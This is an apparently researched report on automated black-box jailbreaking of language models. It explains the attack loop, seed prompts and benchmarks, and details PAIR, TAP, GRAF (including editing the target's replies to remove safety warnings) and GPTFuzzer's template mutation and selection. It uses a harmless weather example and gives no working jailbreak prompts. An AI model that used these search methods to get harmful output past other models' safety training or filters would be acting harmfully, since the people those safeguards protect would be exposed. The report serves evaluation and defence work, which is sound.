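# Automated black-box jailbreaking of language models: search methods and their dependence on the starting prompt

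## What is a black-box jailbreak search, and what does it start from?

A black-box jailbreak search is a program that repeatedly revises the prompts it sends to a language model until the model produces something its developer trained it to refuse. "Black-box" means that the program sees only what the model returns, not its inner workings. Developers and outside evaluators run these searches to find weaknesses before others do. The starting text matters because adapting jailbreaks that people have already written is a very different task from creating one from the request alone.

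A language model is first trained to predict the next word in a huge body of text, much of it from the internet, including material that developers don't want it to repeat. Developers then train it further in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, they show it sample answers of the kind they want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model is trained to predict their preferences, and the first model learns to write answers that the second one scores highly. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes both steps as ways to bring a model closer to human preferences and to curb harmful output. Users see the result when the model refuses a request. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes a refusal mechanism as one by which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines to carry it out. Many products also add filters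 around the model, such as trained classifiers and prompt sanitisers (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025, *Guarding the Guardrails*). An outside user often can't tell whether the model or a filter blocked a request.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past these restrictions. NIST attributes hand-made jailbreaks to two gaps in training. Some use inputs that the safety training didn't cover but the model still understands. Others exploit a conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse. The effect of a jailbreak depends on the model. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 hazardous requests to eight open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), first plainly and then in versions altered by eleven known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%.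 For three of the larger models the share fell, perhaps because they recognised the jailbreaks, though errors in the automatic scoring could also explain it.

### Why automate the search

People are good at jailbreaking models by hand. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) held an online competition with more than 500 participants, who broke the defences in every scenario. The researchers also concede that existing automated attacks are slow and expensive, and that expert humans routinely beat them. The argument for automating the search therefore rests more on cost and coverage than on the strength of the attacks.

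Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023) argue in *GPTFUZZER* that writing jailbreaks by hand takes expertise and time, that new model versions keep arriving, and that human testers overlook things. In their example, a prompt that worked on an older version of ChatGPT failed on the updated one, then worked again once they had added some text at the beginning. Training had blocked the original wording but not similar ones. Searching for these variants by hand, for every prompt and every release, would be tedious.

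Replaying a fixed list of old jailbreaks takes less effort than searching for new ones, but Nasr and colleagues regard it as the main flaw in how researchers test defences. They attacked twelve published defences, most of which were originally reported to have near-zero attack success rates, using a method tuned to each. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, which shows that surviving a fixed list is poor evidence of robustness. Some of those attacks used gradients, and people did the tuning, so the figure does not describe what an off-the-shelf black-box program would achieve.

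Models have become harder to jailbreak. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that the UK AI Security Institute could still jailbreak every frontier model it tested, but that the time needed for some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Jailbreaks for content related to biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. A developer who wants such figures for each model and each category of harm has good reason to automate part of the work.

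### The loop

Nasr and colleagues find that most successful attacks follow the same loop, whether the attacker uses gradients, reinforcement learning, mutation of old prompts, or human trial and error. In a black-box search, the loop runs as follows.

1. The search proposes a prompt.
2. It sends the prompt to the target model, the model under attack, and receives a response.
3. A judge, which is a classifier or another language model, scores the response against the behaviour: a short description of something the target should refuse to do.
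4. If the judge reports a success, the search stops. Otherwise it keeps, changes or discards the prompt and returns to the first step, unless it has used up its query budget, the largest number of prompts it may send for one behaviour.

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, state the problem formally:

$$\text{find } P \text{ such that } \mathrm{JUDGE}(P, R) = 1, \quad \text{where } R \sim q_T(P).$$

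Here $P$ is the prompt, $R$ is the response, and $q_T(P)$ is the probability distribution over the target $T$'s possible responses to $P$. The sign $\sim$ means that the response is drawn at random from this distribution, so the same prompt can fail once and work the next time. Evaluators often remove this randomness by making the target choose its most probable word at every step, as Mazeika and colleagues do. The formula leaves the behaviour implicit, but *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) states it as a harmful goal $G$, which the judge receives along with the response.

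Suppose, as a harmless example, that a developer has trained a model to refuse weather forecasts. The behaviour is "give tomorrow's forecast for Lisbon", and the budget is twenty queries. The search sends its first prompt, the target declines, and the judge returns 0. After the second prompt, the target explains how meteorologists make forecasts but gives none. The judge returns 0 again, because the response must do what the behaviour describes, not just avoid a refusal. After the third prompt, the target gives temperatures and a chance of rain for Lisbon. The judge returns 1, the search stops, and the evaluator records a success at three queries. If all twenty prompts had scored 0, the evaluator would have recorded a failed attack, but that would not prove the target safe, because a twenty-first prompt might have worked.

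The search in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) runs for at most ten rounds and stops at the first success, so the attacker only receives verdicts of failure. If the judge answers only yes or no, the search can't use these verdicts to rank its failed prompts. Any hint about which prompts came closer has to come from the wording of the target's replies or from a judge that gives graded scores.

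Some methods use only part of the loop. *Fair ASR* (2026) divides black-box attacks into families, the simplest of which applies a fixed, hand-made transformation to each request without any search. Another family repeatedly samples variants of a prompt from a fixed source and relies on the number of attempts. A third uses an attacker model, a language model that writes the prompts; the standard example is PAIR, by Chao, Robey and colleagues. The methods also use very different numbers of queries, which makes their published success rates hard to compare.

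### What the attacker can see

An attacker who has the target's weights can compute gradients, which indicate how changing each token (a word or piece of a word) in the prompt would affect the probability of a given reply. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method that uses this access, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG attaches a suffix to the request, uses gradients to choose token substitutions in it, and keeps the substitution that makes an agreeable opening to the reply most probable. A standard run evaluates about 256,000 candidates for one behaviour, and the resulting suffixes sometimes also work on models whose weights the attacker has never seen.

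*Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that direct attacks of this kind need gradients, so they cannot be used on most commercial models. An attacker can only send queries to these models and study the responses, and services differ in how much they return.

Some targets return token probabilities along with the text. This gives the attacker a large advantage, because they can see when a small change has made compliance a little more likely even though the target still refuses. Names for this level of access vary. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) calls it grey-box access, Nasr and colleagues call it black-box access with logits (the raw scores behind the probabilities), and the JailbreakBench leaderboard gives it a separate label. A paper that describes its attack as black-box may therefore have used information that a text-only attacker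 wouldn't have.

In the strict sense, black-box access means only sending text to the model and reading its text replies, which is all PAIR needs. The replies can still carry a lot of information, since a refusal may include a reason and a partial answer suggests which part of the request the model refused.

The attacker may learn even less, only whether a filter blocked the exchange. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues showed in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) that an automated search can succeed with this single bit per query, and without starting from human-written jailbreaks. Their search triggers a great many flags, so they advise defenders to monitor batches of queries as well as checking each exchange.

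### What papers call a seed

The word comes from fuzzing, a way of testing software by feeding a program large numbers of random or altered inputs until something breaks. The seed is the input that the alterations start from, and Yu and colleagues cite several studies from that field in which the choice of seeds strongly affected the whole run. In a jailbreak search, the seed is whatever text the search starts from, apart from the behaviour itself. That covers several rather different things:

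- A template, meaning a reusable prompt with a gap into which any behaviour fits. Yu and colleagues keep the template apart from the question that goes into the gap, and both apart from the finished prompt.
- A pool of templates. GPTFuzzer, the program of Yu and colleagues, starts from a collection that people had posted on the internet.
- The attacker model's instructions and examples. PAIR has three sets of instructions, each built around a different kind of persuasion and each with several worked examples. None of this text goes to the target, which makes it easy to forget that somebody wrote it.
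- A plan for opening a conversation. NIST describes Crescendo, an attack that begins with seemingly harmless messages and works towards its objective over several turns. Researchers first carried it out by hand and later had a language model write the messages.
- A library of strategies, which describe approaches and leave the wording to a model. In *DARWIN* (2026) the attacker consists of such a library and a table of probabilities for choosing the next strategy after a failure.

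The last kind can change during an attack. The library in *DARWIN* grows, so the search may start from a much richer text for the hundredth behaviour than for the first. *Fair ASR* counts this accumulated experience as a resource the attack uses, just as it counts queries. That seems right, because otherwise a method could look efficient on the tested behaviours simply because it had done its resource-intensive work earlier.

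Other uses of the word "seed" cause confusion. Maple and colleagues use "seed prompt" to mean the hazardous request itself, which this report calls the behaviour. *A Layered Input-Output Defense* likewise describes an attacker "seeded with the target behavior". A random seed is a number given to a random-number generator so that a run can be repeated, and changing it gives a different run. Zou and colleagues obtained two suffixes by running GCG twice with different random seeds, not with different human-written starting text.

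Even the seed and the behaviour are harder to separate than the definitions suggest. Zou and colleagues gave one author thirty seconds per behaviour to reword the requests on which their suffixes had failed against GPT-3.5, and nearly all of them then succeeded. GPT-3.5 was a 2023 model and weak by later standards. But if light editing of the request can decide the outcome, two searches with identical seeds can still have different starting points when their requests are worded differently.

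### The test sets

Most papers take their behaviours from three public collections. The oldest is AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues released with GCG. It has 500 harmful strings that the target must reproduce exactly, and 500 harmful behaviours phrased as instructions. Later work mostly uses a 520-entry version of the behaviours. *Activation Surgery* (Jenny, Dentan and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort these entries by subject: 45% concern cyberattacks and bypassing security, 44% misinformation and discrimination, and 11% weapons, chemical agents and murder.

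HarmBench is broader, with 510 behaviours in seven subject areas. Two hundred are plain requests like those in AdvBench, 100 ask for copyrighted text, and 110 come with an image. The other 100 are contextual, meaning that each request refers to background text supplied with it. Mazeika and colleagues included these because a search engine could satisfy many of the plain requests, whereas a question about particular documents needs an answer that nobody has already published.

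JailbreakBench has 100 harmful behaviours in ten categories. Each is paired with a benign behaviour on the same topic, to detect models that look safe only because they refuse anything on a sensitive subject. Of the harmful behaviours, 55% are original, 18% come from AdvBench, and 27% come from HarmBench and a related competition, so good results on all three sets are not independent confirmations. HarmBench and JailbreakBench remain the usual reference points in 2026, for instance in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026).

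Papers report results on these sets as the attack success rate (ASR), the share of behaviours for which the judge records at least one success within the query budget. Definitions vary, and HarmBench's formula counts successful test prompts instead of behaviours, so the same run can have a different ASR under each definition.

Researchers also disagree about how much to publish. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues collect successful prompts in an open archive so that others can reproduce results and use the prompts to train defences. Maple and colleagues withhold their attack prompts, partly to avoid helping attackers and partly because a developer who trains on published prompts can raise a model's score without making it more robust. When prompts are withheld, outsiders need controlled access to check the results.

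## How does an attacker model refine a prompt?

In 2023, Chao and colleagues introduced Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), which uses a second language model to work out why the target refused a prompt and to rewrite it accordingly. The method has four steps, and researchers still use it as a baseline in 2026. Later methods keep its basic loop, but Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) tries several rewrites at once, and multi-turn methods such as GRAF refine a whole planned conversation.

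### PAIR: one prompt, rewritten in a loop

Before a PAIR run, the program gives the attacker model long instructions that specify the behaviour to elicit, the kind of approach to take and the format for its answers. Each round has four steps.

1. The attacker model writes a short assessment of the previous attempt, covering what went wrong and what to change, followed by a new candidate prompt. In the first round there is nothing to assess, so it writes only the prompt.
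2. The program sends the candidate to the target, without the assessment and without any earlier messages.
3. The judge returns 1 or 0, and a 1 ends the search.
4. After a 0, the program adds the prompt, the response and the score to the attacker model's conversation history and starts the next round.

So the attacker model works from a growing record of failures, while the target receives every prompt as the start of a new conversation.

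The loop continues only after a score of 0, so the useful information is in the target's reply. In the Lisbon example, the reply explains how meteorologists work, which shows that the subject is acceptable but the specific request isn't. The next prompt can build on that. PAIR can also use a graded judge. The attacker's instructions describe a scale from 1 to 10, and when Chao and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge on such a scale, they counted only a 10 as a jailbreak.

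PAIR has three sets of instructions for the attacker model, and different streams use different sets. The role-play version tells the model to put the request inside a fictional scene, the logical-appeal version tells it to argue in a way that makes the request seem reasonable, and the authority version tells it to support the request with a reputable source. The worked examples include prompts, target responses and revisions, with a note on why each prompt might work. The choice of version considerably affects the results, as *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) also found.

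Besides these instructions and examples, PAIR's seed includes one piece of text specific to each behaviour, an ideal opening for the target's reply. With an open-weight attacker model, the program also writes the first few characters of the attacker's answer to make sure it uses the right format. Everything except those characters conveys strategy, and all of it is in place before the target receives its first query.

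The choice of attacker model also affects the success rate, though the model isn't text and so isn't part of the seed. Against Vicuna-13B, an open-weight model from 2023, PAIR succeeded on 88% of behaviours with Mixtral as the attacker, 78% with Vicuna and 69% with GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was the largest of the three by the paper's figures. Chao and colleagues suspect that its safety training hindered it and that it was harder to keep to the required format.

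#### Streams and depth

Each run of the loop is called a stream, and the number of rounds in it is its depth. PAIR runs $N$ streams in parallel, each to a maximum depth of $K$, so it sends at most $N \times K$ prompts for one behaviour. Many shallow streams cover a wider range of opening ideas, while a few deep ones would suit a target that can be jailbroken only after many revisions.

Chao and colleagues chose $N = 30$ streams and $K = 3$ rounds, a budget of 90 queries, because most successes came in the first or second round and further rounds added less and less. Beyond 50 rounds, performance fell as the attacker model got stuck in a loop. Streams with the same instructions can still differ because the attacker model samples its words at random.

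#### The original results

The main experiment used the 100 harmful behaviours of JailbreakBench, with Mixtral as the attacker and Llama Guard, a safety classifier, as the judge.

| Target | Behaviours jailbroken | Mean queries per success |
|---|---:|---:|
| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 10.0 |
| Gemini-Pro | 73% | 23.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 56.0 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 13.7 |
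| Claude 2.1 | 0% | none |

The gradient-based GCG used roughly 256,000 queries per behaviour but succeeded on only 56% of the behaviours against Vicuna and 2% against Llama-2. On Vicuna, each PAIR success took about half a minute, cost about three cents and required no graphics processor.

The last column averages only the successful attacks. PAIR used its whole budget of 90 queries on each behaviour it failed to break, and counting those failures raises the GPT-4 average from 23.7 queries to about 58. The low figure for Claude Instant comes from just three successes, so it doesn't measure how hard the other 97 behaviours were.

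All of these targets are now several generations old. Even then, PAIR almost never succeeded against Llama-2 and the Claude models, which had stronger safety training. Chao and colleagues suggested that such targets might need changes to the attacker's instructions, which would mean more human work on the seed.

### TAP: several rewrites at once

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) found two kinds of waste in PAIR. First, its streams all start with an empty history, and many of their first prompts followed nearly identical strategies. Second, most candidates had drifted from the behaviour, so even a fully cooperative target wouldn't have provided what the behaviour describes. In the weather example, such a prompt might ask how forecasting works without mentioning tomorrow or Lisbon.

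TAP uses branching to address the repetition and pruning to address the drift. It adds an evaluator, a language model that checks prompts for relevance and also serves as the judge. The search starts from the behaviour and builds a tree of prompts, one layer per round.

1. For each prompt still in the tree, the attacker model writes $b$ new versions, using that prompt's own history. The number $b$ is the branching factor.
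2. The evaluator compares each new version with the behaviour and removes those that ask for something else. The target hasn't received any of them yet, so this costs no target queries.
3. The program sends the remaining prompts to the target, and the evaluator scores the responses from 1 to 10. A 10 ends the search.
4. If more than $w$ prompts remain, the program keeps the $w$ with the highest scores and deletes the others. The number $w$ is the width of the tree.

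The search stops after $d$ rounds if no prompt has worked. With a branching factor of one and no pruning, the search reduces to a single PAIR stream.

#### Counting the queries

Each round can send $b$ prompts for every prompt that survived the round before. The number of survivors grows by a factor of $b$ until it reaches the width, so the most that $d$ rounds can send is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{d-1} b \cdot \min(b^i, w) \;\le\; b \cdot w \cdot d.$$

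Mehrotra and colleagues used $b = 4$, $w = 10$ and $d = 10$. The sum comes to 340 queries, and the simpler bound on the right, which they quote, to 400. (Their own version of the sum includes one more term.)

As a small example, suppose $b = 2$, $w = 2$ and $d = 3$, and the behaviour is the Lisbon forecast. In the first round, the attacker model writes two prompts. Both ask for the forecast, so the program sends them. They fail but stay in the tree because there is room for two. In the second round, the attacker model writes two new versions of each, making four candidates. One asks about the history of weather balloons, so the evaluator removes it. The program sends the other three and keeps the two with the best scores. The third round produces four more candidates. The evaluator removes one, and the other three fail.

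So far the search has sent $2 + 3 + 3 = 8$ queries to the target, out of a possible $2 + 4 + 4 = 10$. It has also asked the attacker model for 10 prompts and the evaluator for 18 verdicts, 10 on relevance and 8 on responses. The target's query count leaves out these 28 calls, which also cost money.

#### TAP against PAIR

Mehrotra and colleagues compared the two methods on 50 AdvBench behaviours, using Vicuna-13B as the attacker and GPT-4 as the evaluator for both. They added GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus when those models came out in 2024.

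| Target | TAP success | TAP mean queries | PAIR success | PAIR mean queries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Vicuna-13B | 98% | 11.8 | 94% | 14.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 66.4 | 0% | 60.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 76% | 23.1 | 56% | 37.7 |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 28.8 | 60% | 39.6 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 84% | 22.5 | 44% | 47.1 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 16.2 | 78% | 40.3 |
| PaLM-2 | 98% | 16.2 | 86% | 27.6 |
| Gemini-Pro | 96% | 12.4 | 81% | 11.3 |
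| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 116.2 | 24% | 55.0 |

These averages include the failed behaviours, so they differ from those in PAIR's own table. TAP had the higher success rate on every target and sent fewer queries on most of them.

TAP, however, had a query budget several times larger than PAIR's. PAIR failed on every behaviour against Llama-2 and averaged exactly 60.0 queries, which implies a cap of 60. On Claude 3 Opus, TAP averaged nearly twice that apparent cap, so some of its lead there may come from trying longer. Budget is a weaker explanation for TAP's lead on the GPT models, where it averaged far fewer queries than PAIR, although a higher cap can still help with the hardest behaviours.

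The judge also affects the size of the gap. GPT-4 guided the searches and decided the final results, and Mehrotra and colleagues measured its false positive rate at 13%. They therefore also labelled the responses by hand, without knowing which method had produced each one. TAP still led on every target under the hand labels. Its lead shrank from 30 points to 14 on GPT-4 and from 40 to 18 on GPT-4-Turbo, but grew from 16 to 26 on GPT-4o.

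#### Which part does the work

Mehrotra and colleagues removed branching and pruning in turn to measure the effect of each, with GPT-4-Turbo as the target. The full method succeeded on 84% of behaviours with an average of 22.5 queries. Without branching, it used an average of 33.1 queries and succeeded on only 48%, even though they repeated the search 40 times per behaviour and accepted any success. PAIR's success rate was barely lower, at 44%. The comparison is slightly unfair to the version without branching, which generates one candidate per round and sends nothing if that candidate is off topic. Still, the result suggests that relevance checks alone do little for the success rate.

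Without the relevance check, TAP succeeded on 72% of behaviours but needed 55.4 queries. The lower success rate is more surprising than the extra queries, because the check only discards prompts. Mehrotra and colleagues explain that irrelevant prompts can take up all the places in the tree and push out the relevant ones. An off-topic prompt in the history also made the next one up to 50% more likely to be off topic.

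The ten-point scores mattered less than the algorithm suggests. With a yes-or-no judge, which can't rank failed prompts, TAP succeeded on 86% of behaviours using 23.4 queries on average. This was no worse than the result with ten-point scores, and the two-point difference is one behaviour out of 50. At least on this target, TAP seems to have gained more from producing varied, relevant prompts than from ranking the failures.

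An unreliable judge lowers the success rate far more. When GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4 as the judge, the rate fell to 4% because the search kept stopping at responses that GPT-3.5 had wrongly accepted as jailbreaks.

TAP's seed is again the attacker's instructions, which describe a general approach and give worked examples. TAP uses one set of instructions for the whole tree, while PAIR has three. The evaluator's instructions are also fixed in advance, but they define relevance and success rather than a starting point for the prompts. When Mehrotra and colleagues tried shorter attacker instructions without the detailed examples, TAP succeeded on 82% of behaviours against GPT-4-Turbo, almost the same as before, but needed 35.0 queries instead of 22.5. The shorter instructions still described the general approach, so this test reduced the seed without removing it.

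#### Newer targets

TAP's advantage has mostly held up. In *Diagnose Before You Refine*, Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave both methods ten queries on eight newer models. TAP had the higher success rate on all eight by HarmBench's classifier, but it did not always score higher on StrongREJECT, which grades how useful a harmful answer is. *LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark about US crime, found that TAP did worse than the other method on two small models, Gemma-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

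Both methods now succeed much less often against frontier models. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked recent Claude models and counted a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. TAP succeeded in 8.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8, 5.0% on Claude Fable 5 and 8.8% on its successor, Fable 5.1. PAIR reached 7.7% on Opus 4.8 and 4.7% on Fable 5, in smaller runs that covered different numbers of requests. The stricter judging accounts for some of the difference from the older results. On Opus 4.8, the panel confirmed only 15.5% of the PAIR successes reported by the judge inside the loop.

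Franco used a much smaller tree than the original, with a branching factor of 3, a width of 4 and a depth of 3. By the formula above, this tree allowed at most 24 queries, while PAIR's 8 streams of 12 rounds allowed 96. Most successes came within the first one or two refinement steps, so PAIR's additional rounds probably helped little.

### GRAF: refining a planned conversation

PAIR and TAP put the whole request in a single prompt. Multi-turn attacks such as Crescendo spread the request over a conversation, so the target's earlier answers become part of the context for its later ones.

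Some multi-turn methods choose or revise only the next message. Tang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Jailbreaking via Global Refinement and Active Fabrication*, argue that this lets the conversation wander off topic. Their method, GRAF, plans the conversation in advance and then revises all the remaining turns.

1. The attacker model gathers background related to the behaviour. It then writes a path of five questions, which starts with an innocuous one and ends with one whose answer would fulfil the behaviour. It also predicts the target's answers, to keep the questions coherent.
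2. The program sends the next question along with the conversation so far.
3. If the target answers, the attacker model rewrites all the remaining questions to fit what it has said.
4. If the target refuses, the attacker model rewords the question, up to twice. If that fails, it rewrites the path from that point on. If the target still refuses, the program drops the exchange from the conversation and moves to the next question.

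The attack ends when the target answers the last question, or earlier if a response fulfils the behaviour. The program also checks whether the last question still matches the behaviour, much as TAP checks its candidates, and revises the path if it doesn't.

For the Lisbon forecast, a path might start with the city's climate, move on to the current weather over the Atlantic, and end with tomorrow's temperatures. If the target mentions an approaching front in its second answer, GRAF can rewrite the last three questions around it. A method that revises one message at a time could also use this detail, but it would have no updated plan for reaching the forecast.

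The "active fabrication" in the title is a separate step in which the attacker model edits the target's answer before the program adds it to the conversation history. The attacker model removes any safety warnings and smooths over the gaps, because Tang and colleagues argue that warnings and refusals in the history make further refusals more likely. This step requires the ability to edit the conversation history. Many programming interfaces allow this because the user's software sends the full history with each request, but someone typing into an ordinary chat window can't change what the target has already said. GRAF therefore needs more control over the input than PAIR does, though no more information.

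#### How much comes from the plan

Tang and colleagues tested GRAF on HarmBench behaviours, with three paths per behaviour, and counted an attack as successful only if the judge gave it the top score of 5. GRAF succeeded on 95.0% of behaviours against GPT-4o, 94.0% against Llama-3.1-70B, 87.5% against Claude 3.5 Haiku and 39.5% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It averaged 82.1% over six targets, compared with 15.8% for the PAIR baseline.

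That gap probably exaggerates the benefit of a conversation. PAIR reached only 18.5% on GPT-4o here, compared with 78% in the TAP experiments, which used different behaviours, a different judge and a different attacker model. Tang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the attacker, which has its own safety training, and GPT-3.5 had already performed poorly in that role in the original PAIR experiments.

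The tests of GRAF's separate parts are more informative because they keep the attacker, judge and behaviours the same. On a sample of 50 behaviours, the initial paths succeeded 58% of the time without refinement or answer editing, averaged over the six targets. Editing the answers raised the average to 64%, refining the path raised it to 76%, and doing both raised it to 81%. Refinement helped, but the initial paths alone were enough for most of the successes. The full method's benefit varied by target. It raised success from 34% to 80% on Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 78% to 92% on GPT-4o.

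Since the initial path does so much, its source might matter a good deal. Tang and colleagues compared three ways to write it:

- a procedure adapted from Derail, an earlier multi-turn attack, which starts from background related to the behaviour (GRAF's usual method);
- examples of conversations from the work on Crescendo, which the attacker model uses as a pattern;
- a direct request to the attacker model for any path that leads to the behaviour, which they call random initialisation.

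The experiment covered 50 HarmBench behaviours and all six targets. Each method produced three five-question paths per behaviour, and an attack counted as successful if at least one path succeeded. Every path was run both as written and with GRAF's refinement and editing. GRAF improved the success rate with all three kinds of path. On the GPT and Llama models, its results were similarly high whichever kind it started from, but the paper does not claim this for the Claude models.

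They conclude from this that GRAF relies more on its refinement than on the initial path. That is reasonable for the GPT and Llama targets, but the three starting points have a lot in common. Even the "random" paths come from written instructions that ask for five questions, each building on the last, with the restricted request at the end. GRAF's seed includes both those instructions and the path the attacker model writes from them. The experiment changed how the attacker model found its plan but kept the gradual five-question approach throughout.

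## How do methods that mutate a pool of seed prompts work?

PAIR, TAP and GRAF write new prompts for each behaviour. Other methods start from a pool of existing prompts and alter or recombine them to find versions that work. The main design choices are which prompt to change next, how to change it, and where to get the pool.

### From software fuzzing to GPTFuzzer

The term "seed" comes from fuzzing, a software-testing technique that dates from 1990. A fuzzer keeps a pool of inputs to alter. If an altered input crashes the program or reaches code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds it to the pool so that later alterations can build on it.

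GPTFuzzer runs the same loop with templates as the inputs and a language model as the program. Yu and colleagues started it with 77 human-written templates. They kept only templates that could take any request without further editing, and condensed multi-turn ones into a single message. Each round has four steps.

1. The program selects a template from the pool.
2. A language model (ChatGPT in the experiments) mutates the template.
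3. The program inserts a behaviour into the gap and sends the finished prompt to the target.
4. The judge labels the response. After a success, the new template joins the pool. After a failure, the program discards it.

The analogy with software fuzzing is weakest at the fourth step. A software fuzzer can keep an input that hasn't crashed anything yet, because reaching new code is a sign of progress. GPTFuzzer has no comparable sign of progress, so it discards prompts that nearly worked along with those that came nowhere close.

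This matters most when the search targets only one behaviour. The search then stops at the first success, so the pool never grows and every candidate is one mutation away from the starting templates. The pool grows only when the search covers many behaviours. In their main test of this kind, Yu and colleagues tried each new template on 100 behaviours and kept it if it worked for at least one. Their budget of 50,000 queries allowed 500 new templates.

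Fuzzing needs so many verdicts that the judge has to be fast. Yu and colleagues trained a small classifier on hand-labelled responses. They counted an answer with warnings as a success if it still gave the prohibited content. The classifier agreed with their labels on 96% of the validation responses, compared with 92% for GPT-4, and took 37 seconds, while GPT-4 took almost an hour and a half. All of these responses came from ChatGPT, so the 96% doesn't measure the classifier's accuracy on other targets.

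Software fuzzers often change their inputs at random, which would turn a paragraph of English into nonsense. GPTFuzzer therefore gives a language model one of five instructions, called operators:

- *Generate* writes a new template in a similar style but with a different scenario.
- *Crossover* merges two templates into one.
- *Expand* adds material at the beginning.
- *Shorten* condenses the template.
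- *Rephrase* changes the wording but keeps the meaning.

Random sampling lets the same operator produce many different versions of one template.

### Choosing which template to mutate

Some templates work far better than others against a given target, so picking them at random wastes queries. Always picking the best one so far would be risky too, since a template with one lucky success might crowd out better ones that the search has barely tried. One standard compromise is the upper confidence bound (UCB), which gives each template the score

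$$\text{score} = \bar{r} + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n+1}}.$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the template's average reward, $n$ is the number of times the search has selected it, and $N$ is the total number of rounds. The search selects the template with the highest score. The square-root term is a bonus for templates the search has rarely selected, and the constant $c$ sets its size.

UCB can still get stuck on one lineage, meaning a template and its descendants. After a template succeeds early, the search keeps selecting it and adds its successful offspring to the pool. The formula treats each offspring as a separate template, so a dozen near-copies each receive a bonus for being new, and the search uses its budget on variations of one idea.

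Yu and colleagues' alternative, MCTS-Explore, is a version of Monte Carlo tree search. It arranges the templates in a tree, with the original 77 below a common root and each new template below the one it came from. To select a template, the program starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the child with the highest UCB-type score until it reaches a template with no children. The first move therefore chooses among whole branches, each containing an original template and all its descendants.

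Two changes adapt ordinary tree search to this task. At each template on the way down, the program stops with probability $p$ and mutates that template, because otherwise it could never return to one that already had children. The program also reduces the reward for successes deep in the tree. If a new template earns a positive reward $r$ and the path to its parent contains $L$ nodes, every node on the path receives

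$$\max(r - \alpha L,\ \beta),$$

where $\alpha$ is the penalty per node and $\beta$ is a minimum that keeps a success from counting for nothing.

To illustrate one selection step with made-up rewards, suppose the pool began with templates A, B and C, the search has run for ten rounds, and $c = 0.5$.

| Template | Visits | Average reward | Bonus | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 6 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 1.01 |
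| B | 3 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| C | 1 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

The program moves to A. The random draw doesn't end the search there, so the program compares A's two children. A1 has three visits and an average reward of 0.70, which gives a score of 1.17. A2 has one visit and an average reward of 0.20, which gives a score of 0.87. A1 has the higher score and no children, so the program selects it and mutates it.

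Suppose the new template works on 40 of 100 behaviours, so $r = 0.4$. The path from the root through A to A1 has three nodes. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the penalty would reduce the reward to 0.1, which is below the minimum, so each node receives 0.2. A's score drops to 0.93, while C's rises slightly to 0.87 because the search has gone another round without visiting it. If the next round through A has the same result, C overtakes A by 0.89 to 0.87, and the search switches to C. Without the penalty, A would still lead by 0.92 to 0.89.

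### How much selection and mutation contribute

Yu and colleagues tested these choices on Llama-2-7B with the 100 behaviours and 50,000 queries described above, changing only the selection rule or the set of operators each time. Their top-1 ASR is the share of behaviours that the best template breaks, and top-5 ASR is the share that at least one of the best five breaks.

| Version | Top-1 ASR | Top-5 ASR |
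|---|---:|---:|
| Full method (tree search, all five operators) | 60% | 87% |
| UCB selection | 55% | 81% |
| Random selection | 37% | 55% |
| Taking templates in turn | 29% | 59% |
| Crossover only | 47% | 72% |
| Expand only | 39% | 65% |
| Generate only | 37% | 55% |
| Rephrase only | 32% | 59% |
| Shorten only | 23% | 49% |

Most of the benefit of selection came from simply favouring successful templates. UCB's top-1 rate was 18 points above that of random selection, even though UCB produced a very lopsided family tree, as expected. Tree search added only five more points, or five behaviours, and much of that gain could be due to chance, since there is only one figure for each version.

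No single operator did as well as all five together. Crossover came closest, perhaps because it can combine parts of two templates that already work. Shortening alone hardly improved on the best human-written template, which succeeded on 20% of the behaviours without any search.

These figures come from the behaviours that guided the search, so Yu and colleagues also tested templates on 100 new ones. They found these templates in a separate search against ChatGPT, Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B together. The five best achieved a combined ASR of about 80% on Llama-2-70B and over 60% on GPT-4, neither of which the search had queried. These were 2023 models, but the result shows why someone might spend tens of thousands of queries on a template, since it can be reused on new behaviours and models.

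Yu and colleagues concede that the new templates often share expressions or structures with the old ones, so the search rarely finds an entirely new kind of attack. GPTFuzzer also doesn't change the wording of the request, so a simple keyword filter might catch it. GPTFuzzer sometimes succeeds even when all the starting templates failed on their own, but the choice of those templates still affects its results.

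### Genetic algorithms

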